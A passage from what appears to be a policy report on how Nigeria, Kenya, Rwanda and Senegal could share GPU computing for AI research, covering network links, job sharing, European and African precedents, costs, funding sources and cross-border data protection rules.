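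The 23-day calculation assumes that speed, but the training run would have to share the link with other researchers. A run that exchanged 24 gigabytes every four minutes would fill the link about 8 per cent of the time, which other users could probably tolerate. Exchanging data after every step would fill it almost completely for more than two years.

WACREN's supplier, Layer3, installed equipment in data centres in ten African countries and France that could raise the main network's speed to up to 400 gigabits a second, according to Nairametrics' *Layer3 successfully delivers core network solution for WACREN's AC3 project* (2025). To reach that speed, WACREN would still have to pay for capacity on the cables between the data centres.

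The companies Phase3 and Sonatel opened a 3,500-kilometre overland fibre route between Nigeria and Senegal in May 2025, according to *West Africa's Digital Backbone* (Ranjan, 2025). A signal would take at least 35 milliseconds to travel from Lagos to Dakar and back. The route also gives both countries an alternative to undersea cables.

Kenya and Rwanda have the best connections of any two partners. Liquid Intelligent Technologies has announced 100-gigabit links to Nairobi and Kigali, and in February 2026 the Paratus Group opened a 2,000-kilometre route from Mombasa to Goma that passes through both cities, according to Africa Bandwidth Maps' *Paratus Announces 2,000-Km Goma-to-Mombasa (G2M) Fibre Route From DRC To Kenya* (2026). Uganda lies between them, and its research network, RENU (2026), upgraded its backbone to 200 gigabits a second in October 2025. The newest commercial route from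 Nairobi to Kampala opened with a capacity of 1,000 gigabits a second and can expand to 30,000, according to w.media's *Seacom opens new high-capacity route connecting Kenya to Uganda* (2026). At 100 gigabits a second, Kenya and Rwanda would lose only about three days by exchanging every 30 steps.

The network is weakest between east and west. Traffic from Lagos to Nairobi can go south through Cape Town or north through Europe, and the round trip probably takes 100 milliseconds or more either way. DiLoCo can easily tolerate that delay, which adds little to a 19-second transfer. In the supercomputer test, messages to Frontier and back took 347 milliseconds. The Pluralis method is much more sensitive to delay because it passes data between machines within each step. Its operators refused any machine with a delay above 80 milliseconds, so a model split between Lagos and Nairobi would probably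 run badly, though one split between Nairobi and Kigali could work.

Undersea cables have far more capacity than a research pool could use. 2Africa, which lands in Senegal, Nigeria and Kenya, has a design capacity of up to 180,000 gigabits a second on some sections. But in March 2024, damage to four cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted the internet across much of West Africa, including Nigeria. Two months later, faults on two cables along the east coast slowed connections in Kenya, Rwanda and several of their neighbours. Repairs can take weeks because a ship has to find the break and lift the cable.

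Rwanda is landlocked and reaches undersea cables through its neighbours. Kenya's TEAMS cable, for instance, reaches Rwanda through cross-border agreements with other networks, according to TEAMS's *Extending gigabit capacity beyond Kenya's borders* (2026). A cut on land in Uganda could therefore disconnect Rwanda from the pool even if every undersea cable were working.

With ordinary joint training, any such cut would stop the run at all four sites. With low-communication training, the sites would miss a few exchanges during a break of an hour or two. During a longer break, the isolated site could train alone for a while, but its copy of the model would drift further from the others, and it might have to discard that work and start again from the shared model. The remaining sites could continue without it.

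### Job sharing

Job sharing avoids most of these difficulties, because each job runs entirely at one site. A researcher in Kigali would tell a shared booking system how many GPUs and how much memory the job needs, and how long it is expected to run. The system would look for a site that meets those needs and can start soon. It would then copy the data, the starting model and a package of all the necessary software to that site, so that the program runs the same way there. When the job finished, the researcher would get the trained model back.

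The data and model have to cross the network only once before training, and the trained model once afterward. Further training an eight-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens keeps a server with eight H100s busy for 42 hours. The tokens take up about 40 gigabytes, and the model adds 16 in each direction. Transferring all of this takes under ten minutes at 1 gigabit a second, or just over an hour and a half at 100 megabits a second. Speech takes more space, but 1,000 hours of uncompressed recordings at a quality suitable for speech recognition take up only about 115 gigabytes.

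A cable cut during the job does no harm unless it lasts until the results are due. The sites don't need the same chips either, as long as the booking system records which chips each one has. Sites could also pass a long job between them, for example if Nairobi had to shut its machine down and Lagos took over. The saved state of an eight-billion-parameter model in training is at most 128 gigabytes, which would take less than two minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link.

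Choosing the best site requires an estimate of how long the job would wait in each queue. Palanciyan and colleagues obtained these estimates without special access by using Slurm, a program that manages the queues on many supercomputers and can estimate when a job would start without submitting it. The estimated waits tend to be too long because they are calculated as if every job ahead will run for the full time its owner requested, so the researchers shortened them using records of past jobs.

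They tested the planner on a simulated training run that could use LUMI, Snellius or both. Without queues, the two machines together would finish in 1.1 days. When LUMI had a 40-hour queue, the planner assigned all the work to Snellius, which finished in 1.6 days, before LUMI would have started. The projection used simplified queues, but it shows how assigning a whole job to one machine can be faster than splitting it across two, even when both are possible.

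WACREN may already have some of what such a scheme needs. GÉANT mentions a "federated HPC infrastructure" at WACREN, meaning linked high-performance computers with separate owners, and expects the Cape Town link to connect it to projects elsewhere. That could save Nigeria and Senegal from building a system from scratch, although UbuntuNet's members would have to join for Kenya and Rwanda to benefit.

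Many research projects consist of separate jobs anyway. A team that wants to compare 40 combinations of settings can send ten to each country and collect the scores. Testing a model in many languages or transcribing a radio archive can be divided the same way.

Job sharing still limits each job to what the largest site can run, so with 200 H100s in Nigeria, the eight-billion-parameter run would take the same 105 days. It also adds no computing time when every site is busy, so the gain depends on how often machines in one country are idle while researchers in another are waiting.

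## What do existing shared computing schemes show?

Researchers in Africa and Europe already share computers across borders, but existing schemes divide each machine among many projects. Nigeria's October proposal would instead use many machines together to train one model. The most productive schemes are shared centres. Some add elements of job sharing, such as a common login or application process, but none offers joint training as a regular service.

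### The African Compute Initiative

The newest shared centre for African researchers is the African Compute Initiative at the University of Cape Town. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) are funding it through a £58 million programme called AI for Development. The university announced the initiative in March 2026 and aimed to have its machine running within 12 months, according to the university's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026).

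Neither the university nor IDRC appears to have published the planned number of GPUs. IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* gives the budget as 8.4 million Canadian dollars over three years, or about US$6 million. If the university spent half of that on servers with eight H100 GPUs each, at $300,000 to $500,000 per server, it could buy six to ten servers, or 48 to 80 GPUs. That would be eight to 13 times the computing power of Senegal's Taouey.

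The university expects about 100 active users in the first year and 300, from at least five institutions, by the end of the third. If the cluster had 64 H100s, 100 users could each have 5,600 GPU-hours a year, enough to train an existing eight-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens 16 times. With 300 users, each would have about 1,900 hours. But one team training such a model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would need the whole cluster for 11 months.

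Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to prepare jobs offline, submit them when they have a connection and collect the results later. They will also be able to use machines at partner institutions by logging in with their own university's credentials, so some jobs would run there rather than at the shared centre. The university is hiring four more technical staff and reusing software from ilifu, a research cloud that has served more than 1,000 astronomers and biologists since 2015. It also plans to install solar panels that would generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year, which is less than two servers with eight H100 chips each would use, including cooling.

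The African Compute Initiative held its first workshop in Cape Town on 7 and 8 May 2026. *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026) reports that participants wanted storage, technical support and training as much as hardware. Rob Simmonds, who helps run ilifu, warned that a cluster loses value fastest in its first 18 months, so starting quickly and running reliably matter more than top speed. If a pool's members spent a year negotiating after its GPUs arrived, the GPUs would lose much of their value in that time.

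The workshop did not settle who should get the computing time. Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at the university, listed four meanings of fairness: equal shares of the machine, equal waiting times, equal access for institutions, and better access for underrepresented groups. These can conflict. If a university with 90 researchers and one with ten each get half the machine, each researcher at the smaller one has nine times as much time as one at the larger. Equal waiting times are also hard to provide, because a job that needs 64 GPUs can start only when all 64 are free. To start it as soon as a one-GPU job, the operators would have to leave GPUs idle while they cleared space. The large training runs that Nigeria's proposal is meant to support would be the hardest jobs to fit into such a system.

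### Italy's GPU-hours for African start-ups

Italy and the United Nations Development Programme launched the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome in June 2025. It gives Africans 1.5 million GPU-hours on Leonardo, Cineca's supercomputer in Bologna. This time is donated, so the African countries do not pool any computing power.

Reports differ on whether all the hours come from Leonardo. When the hub announced the hours in Nairobi, Italy's ambassador to Kenya mentioned Cineca together with credits from Amazon and Microsoft, and The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution* reported that all three had supplied the hours. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *From Turin, the AI Hub Ignites Africa-Europe AI Collaboration and Matchmaking* (2026) lists 1.5 million hours from Cineca and, separately, $3 million in cloud credits. The embassy's version is later and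 more precise, so it is probably right.

Most of Leonardo's GPUs are a version of the A100. If each performs 150 trillion FLOP a second, 1.5 million GPU-hours provide 8.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about 570,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The whole allocation would be just enough to train one eight-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. An even split would let each of the 130 innovators train an existing model of that size on 10 billion more tokens about 13 times, which is a useful amount for most start-ups.

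Italy's gift of 1.5 million GPU hours on the Leonardo supercomputer is a small share of the machine's capacity, just over 1 per cent of what its nearly 14,000 GPUs can supply in a year. At May 2026 rental prices, the same number of hours on H100 GPUs would cost about $4.2 million at the world average and $7.7 million in Africa.

The hub appears not to have published how many of the hours the innovators have used. In March 2026 the embassy reported that more than 50 start-ups were running live workloads, apparently counting those on commercial clouds. By June all 130 had used GPUs on Leonardo, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). One of them, Crane AI Labs, had run a model for Luganda, a Ugandan language. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) lists "1.5M GPU Hours Deployed", but "deployed" probably means allocated, because using all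 those hours between the February announcement and the June event would have required about 490 GPUs running day and night.

The hub mainly serves companies, whereas the Nigerian proposal was for researchers. The hub also depends on Italy's continued interest. It aims to give more than 200 innovators access to infrastructure by 2028, which could mean more computing time or the same amount divided among more people.

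### The Rockefeller Foundation and Cassava

The Rockefeller Foundation's arrangement with Cassava Technologies covers some of the foundation's grantees in Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda, but none in Senegal. In November 2025, Cassava named three of the organisations: Digital Green, which runs an advice service for farmers in Ethiopia and Kenya; Jacaranda Health, which sends health information to mothers in Kenya; and Rising Academies, whose software helps teach children in four countries, including Rwanda. These organisations need much of their computing power for inference, such as answering farmers' questions, though Jacaranda also develops its own language models.

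University researchers without a Rockefeller grant get nothing from this scheme. The announcement omits the number of GPU-hours, the price and how the two organisations divide the cost, so it is unclear how much of the access is bought and how much is discounted or donated. ITWeb Brainstorm reported that Cassava had not yet announced prices for its GPU service. It also cited a survey by Zindi, a network of African data scientists, in which only 1 per cent had GPUs on their own premises and 4 per cent could afford to rent them in the cloud. Those who could afford to rent had about $1,000 a month to spend, enough for two hours a day on A100s.

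Cassava owns and runs the machines, and the foundation chooses who uses them. This arrangement took far less negotiation than a treaty between governments would. A government could copy it by buying a block of computing hours and awarding them to researchers through an open competition.

### EuroHPC: who pays and who hosts

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is the fullest example of countries sharing public supercomputers. The European Union (EU) set it up in 2018. By March 2026, its board included the European Commission, 37 states and three industry associations, according to EuroHPC's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). It has machines in Finland, Italy, Spain, Germany, Slovenia and several other countries.

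Each machine is a shared centre hosted by either a single EU country or a group of participating states, called a hosting consortium. LUMI, the Finnish machine in the three-supercomputer training test, belongs to a consortium of about ten countries. The table shows the main rules in the regulation that the EU adopted in 2021 and has since amended.

| | High-end machine | Mid-range machine |
|---|---|---|
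| Owner | EuroHPC | EuroHPC and the host countries jointly |
| EU's share of the purchase and running costs | Up to 50% | Up to 35% |
| Who pays the rest | Host country or consortium | Host country or consortium |
| EuroHPC's share of computing time | In proportion to the EU's payment, at most 50% | In proportion to the EU's payment, at most 35% |
| Who gets the remaining time | Host country or consortium | Host country or consortium |

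Suppose a high-end machine costs €200 million over its life. The EU pays €100 million, and three countries in a consortium pay €60 million, €30 million and €10 million. EuroHPC gets half of the computing time and opens it to researchers from all the participating countries. The consortium's members decide how to divide the other half. If they divide it in proportion to what each paid, they get 30, 15 and 5 per cent of the machine's total time.

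Would-be hosts compete for each machine. They must estimate its lifetime cost, describe their building and network connections, and show that they have run similar systems. The government must also commit in writing to pay its share of the running costs, which deals with the common African problem of donated servers that nobody has the money to run. A country that wins a machine must wait at least five years before competing for another new one of that kind, which helps spread the machines among countries.

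The EU's money makes this much easier. Each country pays directly only for a machine at home or one it has chosen to support through a consortium, but its researchers can compete for time on all of them. For 2021 to 2027, the regulation set the EU's contribution at up to €3.08 billion and required the participating states to match it. Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya have no comparable common budget to make paying for a machine abroad easier to accept.

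### How researchers get time on EuroHPC machines

Researchers apply for part of EuroHPC's share of computing time through its calls for proposals. The time is free for public researchers. In return, they must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, take part in outreach events and write a final report, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The regulation also requires most users to follow open-science rules when they publish, but exempts small companies working on their own products. EuroHPC can sell up to a fifth of its time on each machine to commercial users at market prices.

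The calls are for different sizes and kinds of project. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from a Czech supercomputing centre, and EuroHPC's own presentation give these timetables:

| Call | Purpose | Deadlines | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Test how well a program runs on a machine | Monthly | 2 weeks |
| Development | Write and improve programs | Monthly | 2 to 3 weeks |
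| AI for Science | AI research | Six a year | 1 month |
| Regular | Large projects | Two a year | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | Very large projects | Two a year | 6 months |

For the biggest projects, the wait can be much longer than the table shows. A team that missed the Extreme Scale deadline on 4 May 2026 had to wait for the next one, on 19 October, and would get a decision by April 2027, almost a year after it was ready to apply. Expert reviewers need time to compare expensive proposals, but in AI a year is long enough for the planned model to become outdated. An African pool would have to decide on large training runs faster.

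Countries that host EuroHPC supercomputers allocate their own share of computing time separately. IT4Innovations, for example, runs its own calls for Czech machines, so a Czech researcher can apply to both IT4Innovations and EuroHPC. The researcher's work then runs on one machine, as it would under job sharing. The 2021 regulation provides for a single point of entry to all EuroHPC machines, but EuroHPC does not routinely combine them to train one model.

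EuroHPC has also helped countries that host no machine. It supports national competence centres, which advise local companies and researchers on using supercomputers. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) reports 33 of these centres. Montenegro's centre, EuroCC Montenegro, reported in *Uhura Solutions Awarded Extension and Additional HPC Resources on Leonardo Supercomputer* (2026) that Uhura Solutions, which develops language models for the financial sector, received 4,500 node-hours over 12 months. A node on the main part of Leonardo is a server with four GPUs, so the award came to 18,000 GPU-hours, 50% more than the average African innovator received on the same machine.

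Researchers in Nigeria or Kenya cannot normally apply to these calls. The regulation reserves EuroHPC's share for users in the EU and in countries associated with certain EU programmes, although the board can make exceptions. A host can open its own share to more users, and Italy presumably used its half of Leonardo for the AI Hub. The four African countries could set up their pool in the same way, reserving the common share for members and letting each host give some of its own time to outsiders.

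### What the AI Factories changed

EuroHPC's first machines mostly served science and engineering, including climate models and drug design. In June 2024 the EU amended EuroHPC's regulation to create AI Factories, which combine an AI supercomputer with data storage, training and technical advice. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2024) invited countries to apply to host them that September. By March 2026 it had chosen 19 factories and 13 "antennas", which help users in other countries work remotely on a factory's machine. Rwanda, which has no documented public GPU cluster, could run something like an antenna in an African scheme.

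The factories also made access quicker for companies. According to Adra (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics, companies that need a medium amount of GPU time can use a "Fast Lane", which has no deadlines and handles applications in the order they arrive. Large projects still go to a panel of experts. The scientific calls for AI research can use up to a quarter of EuroHPC's share of computing time. A small African pool could also decide quickly on small jobs and have experts review big ones, since most of its applicants would want only a few hundred or a few thousand GPU-hours.

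The factories and antennas have raised €2.6 billion. EuroHPC expects each of the largest factories to have about 25,000 advanced AI chips, or 25 times the high estimate for the four African countries at the end of 2027. If the chips were H100s, a factory that ran nothing else could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about four months. In practice, a factory has to serve many projects at once. The European Commission argued in 2025 that even factories of this size could develop only mid-range AI models, and proposed much larger "gigafactories" for the most advanced ones.

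Each gigafactory would have more than 100,000 chips and cost €4 billion to €5 billion. EuroHPC and the participating states would buy the gigafactories jointly, but a member state would commit to paying only for sites on its own territory, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. The joint purchase would therefore not oblige a government to pay directly for a data centre in another country.

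### Delays and complaints in Europe

EuroHPC has given Europe more computing power. The Commission's evaluation reports that the EU's combined capacity among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers grew almost 16-fold between 2017 and 2024. Computers improved everywhere in those years, so the EU's share of the world total is a better measure. That share rose from 12 to 20.8 per cent, though it includes machines that countries bought by themselves. The Commission also helps to fund and govern EuroHPC, the body it was evaluating.

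EuroHPC chose hosts in Ireland and Hungary in 2022, but in March 2026 it still listed both of their supercomputers as "in preparation", even though it had money, rules and staff with experience of earlier purchases. The African pool has none of these yet. EuroHPC's AI Factories were due to start operating gradually during 2026, about two years after the legal change that created them.

Demand is another problem. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's call for AI researchers, *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*, warns that parts of some machines may have limited availability because of high demand. Free computing time will probably always attract more applicants than a public centre can serve, so a pool would need a way to turn some down from the day it opened.

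Private contributions have also fallen far short of the €900 million minimum that the 2021 regulation required from private members. ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported in November that the EU's auditors saw "huge difficulties" in meeting such targets at EuroHPC and one other body. The companies can bid to build the supercomputers and already have access to some of the research money, so they may see little reason to contribute. African governments that hope data centre companies will donate GPUs to a research pool are likely to face the same problem.

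EuroHPC's purchases have also led to a lawsuit. The computer maker Lenovo challenged the first round, in which bidders got credit for the value they would add within the EU, and lost in 2022. The four African countries would almost certainly buy American chips, so they would have fewer local suppliers to favour, but they could still argue over whose companies should install and run the machines.

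### Donated machines in southern Africa

African countries have shared scientific computers for more than a decade, mostly through South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC). The centre ships retired supercomputers to partner institutions and lets researchers abroad use its own machine over the internet. Many people have trained on the retired machines, but the centre's own machine has probably done more computing.

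The shipments began in 2013, when a Texas university retired a supercomputer called Ranger and split it into racks, 40 of which went to Africa. The CHPC wanted to prepare partner countries for the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope with most of its African dishes in South Africa. Processing the telescope's data will take enormous computing power. The effort became the HPC Ecosystems Project, which had installed 35 systems in 11 countries by the end of 2023. *Ten years of the HPC Ecosystems Project*, by Johnston, Timm and colleagues, is an unusually frank account of how it went.

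Around 2018 only six of the first 15 systems were working. Three of the nine sites that used the CHPC's software had a working system, compared with three of the five that used their own. The sites that could write their own software probably started with more experienced staff, so the software may not explain the difference. Some recipients had little experience with Linux, the operating system that the machines used. Others had no budget, or had not told their researchers that the machine existed. Customs and shipping could delay delivery for months or years, and trained technicians often left for better jobs.

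Johnston and colleagues responded by training people before the hardware arrived and moving to OpenHPC, a software package that many other centres use. They recommend that each site have at least two technicians, committed users and a steering committee that includes senior managers. They also warn that the number of installed systems does not show how much science people do with them. The project has shipped 35 systems, but it still needs better ways to check what happens after delivery, and it is unclear how many still work.

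The University of Namibia, a successful site in the project, received two racks, but only one was working in 2023. Staff ran 24 of that rack's 48 servers and kept the others for spare parts, according to Shapopi, Limbo and Backes (2023) in *Namibia's first high performance computer*. Together, the 24 servers performed about 2 trillion high-precision operations a second, roughly a quarter of the rated speed of one V100. Researchers still used the rack to map soil carbon, simulate a deadly flood and analyse telescope data for three student theses. The university was also the first site in the project to use OpenHPC.

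The same team found that copying 1 gigabyte from Johannesburg to Namibia typically took more than 11 minutes in 2019, four times as long as copying it from Germany. At that speed, a 16-gigabyte model would take three hours to arrive. Job sharing would still work with such a delay, but joint training would be impractical unless the link improved. Files sent to Johannesburg usually arrived in under a minute, so the cause was probably a setting at one end rather than the cable.

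The project had reached 36 sites by 2025, half of them outside South Africa, according to *HPC Ecosystems Project* (Johnston, 2026). One idea for 2026 is true job sharing, in which partner sites would run some of the separate calculations that the European physics laboratory CERN already distributes around the world. More retired hardware was available in Texas, but in May 2026 the project was still looking for money to ship it. Meanwhile, students at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg were using donated machines to train for international competitions, as CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline* describes.

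### South Africa's central machine

The CHPC's own supercomputer, Lengau, has been running since 2016. Sithole (2026), in *Africa's Readiness to Adopt HPC, Cloud and Quantum*, reports that over a recent six months, partners elsewhere in Africa accounted for 15 per cent of its active research programmes and 23 per cent of the hours used, or about 25 million processor-core hours. Fifteen racks like Namibia's, with half their servers running day and night, would supply about as many hours in six months, but on much older and slower processors. Researchers who use Lengau from abroad also don't have to repair the hardware.

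This is good evidence for a shared centre, though most of the work was not AI. The CHPC's GPU cluster has been in service since 2018 and has only 30 V100s, fewer than Taouey has. In April 2026 the centre was installing a new machine about four times as fast as Lengau.

Cooperation between governments has been much slower. In 2016, science ministers from the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a group of 16 countries, approved a framework for sharing computers, data and research networks. Officials were still preparing a plan to carry it out in 2025, according to CSIR's *SADC officials convene to finalise regional cyberinfrastructure implementation plan*. That year, ministers approved a five-year strategy that also covers AI. In the meantime, South Africa let researchers in other countries use a machine it already had.

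The HPC Ecosystems Project's *Official Partner Countries & Institutes* (2024) lists Kenya but none of the other three countries in the Nigerian proposal. Kenyans have also used about 61 million processor-core hours on Lengau, or 35 per cent of all use by African partners since it opened. Only Ghana has used more. Kenya would therefore bring to a pool many researchers who already know how to work on a computer in another country, even if it had few GPUs to offer.

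## What would the governments have to agree on?

A pool of 1,000 current GPUs would cost about $97 million in its first year, or roughly $25 million a year if the four governments spread the purchase over the life of the equipment. None of the large African AI funds announced since 2025 appears to have money ready for it. The law is less of an obstacle. US rules let companies ship AI chips to all four countries without a licence, and the countries' data protection laws allow personal data to be sent abroad on conditions that a common contract could mostly meet. No regional bloc includes all four, so they would probably need an agreement of their own.

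### The price of 1,000 GPUs

Nvidia sells many of its newer chips in racks of 72, so 14 racks would provide 1,008 GPUs. In late 2025 the research firm Bernstein estimated that a rack of GB200 chips cost $3.4 million, plus $2.5 million for the building, power equipment and cooling, according to an Investing.com article, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Fourteen racks would cost about $83 million in total. Each of these GPUs does the work of more than two H100s.

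Prices have risen since then because memory chips are scarce. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, makes up 63 per cent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Three companies make most of the world's supply of the underlying memory chips. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* reported that many servers shipping from early 2027 would cost over 15 per cent more. It also gives Nvidia's gross margin as about 75 per cent, so Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of the price. If memory is 63 per cent of those costs, its price would have to almost double to explain the whole increase.

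The newest racks, called Vera Rubin, cost much more. Morgan Stanley estimates that each costs $7.8 million, including $2 million for memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*.

| Purchase | Computers | Building, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB200 racks, late 2025 | $47.6 million | $35 million | $82.6 million |
| 14 GB200 racks, 15% dearer | $54.7 million | $35 million | $89.7 million |
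| 14 Vera Rubin racks | $109 million | At least $35 million | At least $144 million |

The second row is probably the best guide for an order placed now. The governments could convert it to a yearly cost using the method Epoch AI applies to a very large American data centre. Under that method, the yearly cost is 24 per cent of the price of the computers plus 13 per cent of the price of the building, which covers replacement and the cost of capital. For the pool, that comes to $13.1 million a year for the computers and $4.6 million for the building.

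Electricity would add about $5 million a year. The racks would draw about 1.8 megawatts, or 2.7 with cooling and losses, and Epoch AI assumes an average load of 71 per cent. At the American price Epoch AI uses, the bill would be $1.4 million, but Nigerian data centres pay three to four times as much for the power they generate themselves. Staff, repairs and network links might cost another $2 million. The total would be about $25 million a year, or $2.80 per GPU-hour.

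This estimate depends on how long the chips last. In Epoch AI's model, replacing them after three years raises the total yearly cost by about half. The governments could avoid spending $35 million on a building by renting space in an existing data centre, if they found one that could cool such dense racks.

Renting the GPUs themselves may be cheaper than the African price of $13.55 an hour suggests. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The world average of $7.32 that Sarah Rees gave in May was perhaps based on large cloud companies' list prices. At $2.74, a thousand H100s would cost $24 million a year, rather than $119 million at the African price. For about the same $25 million, the governments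 could own chips with more than twice the power, but they would lose that advantage if the chips sat idle half the time.

Rental prices also change quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that more than half of suppliers had no 64-GPU systems left, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. A pool that relied on renting would need a budget with ample room for price increases.

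### Dividing the bill

If the four countries split the cost equally, each would pay a little over $6 million a year. That would be hard on Rwanda, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of Nigeria's. If each country paid in proportion to its economy, Nigeria would pay about $15 million, Kenya $7 million, Senegal $2 million and Rwanda $800,000. If they then divided computing time by payment, as EuroHPC does with its host countries, Rwanda would get the equivalent of 32 GPUs. That is a small share of the pool but far more than in any public machine documented in Rwanda today.

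The governments would also have to agree on a currency for their contributions. Nvidia's prices are in dollars, and the devaluation of the naira has already made computing less affordable in Nigeria, according to GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*. If Nigeria promised a fixed sum in naira and the currency then lost a third of its value, the pool would receive $5 million less a year. A promise in dollars would leave that risk with the Nigerian treasury.

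GSMA also puts the price of a GPU at 75 per cent of yearly output per person in Kenya and 69 per cent in Senegal. Those percentages must refer to a cheap model that costs about $1,500. GSMA prices Nvidia's most powerful chips at up to $40,000, or up to about 20 times Kenya's yearly output per person. Few university departments could buy even one of these without outside money.

### Funds that might pay

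At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments declared that they would set up the largest fund, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund with public, private and philanthropic money. No contributor appears to have announced a payment into it since. Enza Capital, a Nairobi investment firm, has a separate fund with a similar name, the AI Africa Fund. Whitehead (2026), in *Enza Capital Reaches $21m First Close for AI Africa Fund*, reports that Enza has raised about $21 million towards a target of $60 million. As a venture fund, it needs to invest in companies that might make a profit, which a free service for researchers would not.

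The African Development Bank's plan has advanced further. According to African Business' *From pilots to platforms* (2026), in February 2026 the bank was about to start designing a framework for up to $10 billion in phased investments, with no timetable. By October the bank and its partner, the United Nations Development Programme, had turned this into a plan to "orchestrate" $1 billion a year for ten years, starting with five countries and reaching 20 by the end of 2027. UNDP (2026) does not name the five countries or report any money raised. "Orchestrate" probably means most of the money would come from other governments, lenders and investors.

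The projected benefits have also shrunk, from a reported hope of up to 45 million jobs by 2035 in African Business to 25 million in UNDP's October figure. The examples in UNDP's announcement are services such as spoken advice for farmers and credit tools for market traders, so a research pool isn't an obvious fit. But the plan includes help preparing public projects for financing, which the October proposal badly needs. The pool would take only $25 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of $1 billion.

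In November 2026, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed a second $10 billion fund. The Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund would anchor a wider $50 billion, according to Whitehead's (2026) *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*. Nobody appears to have put money into the fund yet.

Some smaller sums have already been committed or spent. In April 2026 the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, committed $100 million to Raxio, a company with data centres from Ethiopia to Angola, as Ndege reports. According to UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* (2025), UNDP spent $4.5 million on clean energy systems between 2020 and 2024 and plans to use such systems to power shared GPUs for start-ups and universities. Kenya and Rwanda are among the six countries the report lists for the next phase.

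Ndege describes African governments' investment in AI infrastructure as low. At the Africa Forward Summit in May 2026, 30 heads of state signed a declaration committing them to "mobilise public and private investment" in regional data centres and compute. It also called for African and French institutions to invest together, so French public lenders are worth asking. Donors already pay for the shared machines at Galaxy Backbone and the University of Cape Town, and may be the most likely source of money for a first stage. But $25 million a year is about 12 times the yearly budget of the Cape Town initiative.

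### Personal data that crosses a border

Text and speech collections contain a lot of personal data. A newspaper archive names thousands of people, and a recorded call may include a farmer's voice, name and village. All four countries have data protection laws that restrict sending such data abroad.

| Country and law | When data may leave | Additional conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, Data Protection Act 2023 | A law, contract or certificate binds the recipient to adequate protection, or an exception such as informed consent applies | The sender must record the legal basis for the transfer |
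| Kenya, Data Protection Act 2019 | The sender has given the regulator proof of safeguards, or the transfer is necessary for a listed purpose | Sensitive data needs consent as well as safeguards, and the government can require some processing to stay in Kenya |
| Rwanda, Law 058/2021 | The regulator authorises it, the person consents, or it is necessary for a listed purpose | The parties need a written contract, and storage abroad needs a certificate from the regulator |
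| Senegal, Law 2008-12 | The other country gives sufficient protection, or the regulator accepts the sender's guarantees | The sender must inform the regulator first |

Rwanda's conditions are probably the hardest to meet. To train a speech model in Lagos, a researcher in Kigali would need either permission or the speakers' consent, as well as a contract with the Nigerian site and, for data stored there, the certificate. Kenya's conditions could also be difficult to meet, because it counts ethnic origin and health as sensitive data. Recordings labelled with each speaker's ethnic group would therefore need the speakers' consent before leaving the country.

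These steps could take much longer than the computing. One server can adapt an existing model in about two days, and a regulator could easily take longer to answer a letter. The four regulators could shorten the process by approving one standard contract in advance for every site in the pool. The contract would limit how the site could use the data and require it to delete its copy after the job and report any leak.

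The African Union's Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, offers limited help because it leaves data transfers between African Union countries, such as from Nairobi to Lagos, to national law. Governments adopted it in 2014, and it came into force in June 2023 after 15 had ratified it. Countries that ratify it must pass a data protection law and set up an independent regulator. Personal data can be sent outside the African Union only if the receiving country protects it adequately or the sender's regulator approves the transfer.

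The convention matters indirectly, because Kenya's 2021 regulations treat any country that has ratified it as having suitable safeguards. Rwanda and Senegal had ratified it by June 2023, but Nigeria had not. Unless Nigeria has done so since, Kenyan data can go to Rwanda or Senegal more easily than to Nigeria, where most of the pool's public GPUs would probably be. The regulations also accept a reciprocal data protection agreement with Kenya, and a chapter on data in the four-country agreement could serve as one.

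### Sending updates instead of data

Joint training avoids part of this problem because the sites exchange updates instead of data. Kenyan recordings would stay in Kenya, so the rules on transfers would not apply to the recordings themselves. Each site could download its own copy of text from the public web, so partners would not have to send it to each other.

The updates can still carry some information about people. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han of MIT showed in 2019 that somebody who sees the gradient from a very small batch can reconstruct the images or sentences in that batch. This would be much harder in the four-country run because, with exchanges every 500 steps, each update would combine the effects of about 500 million tokens from one site, and any one sentence would change it only slightly.

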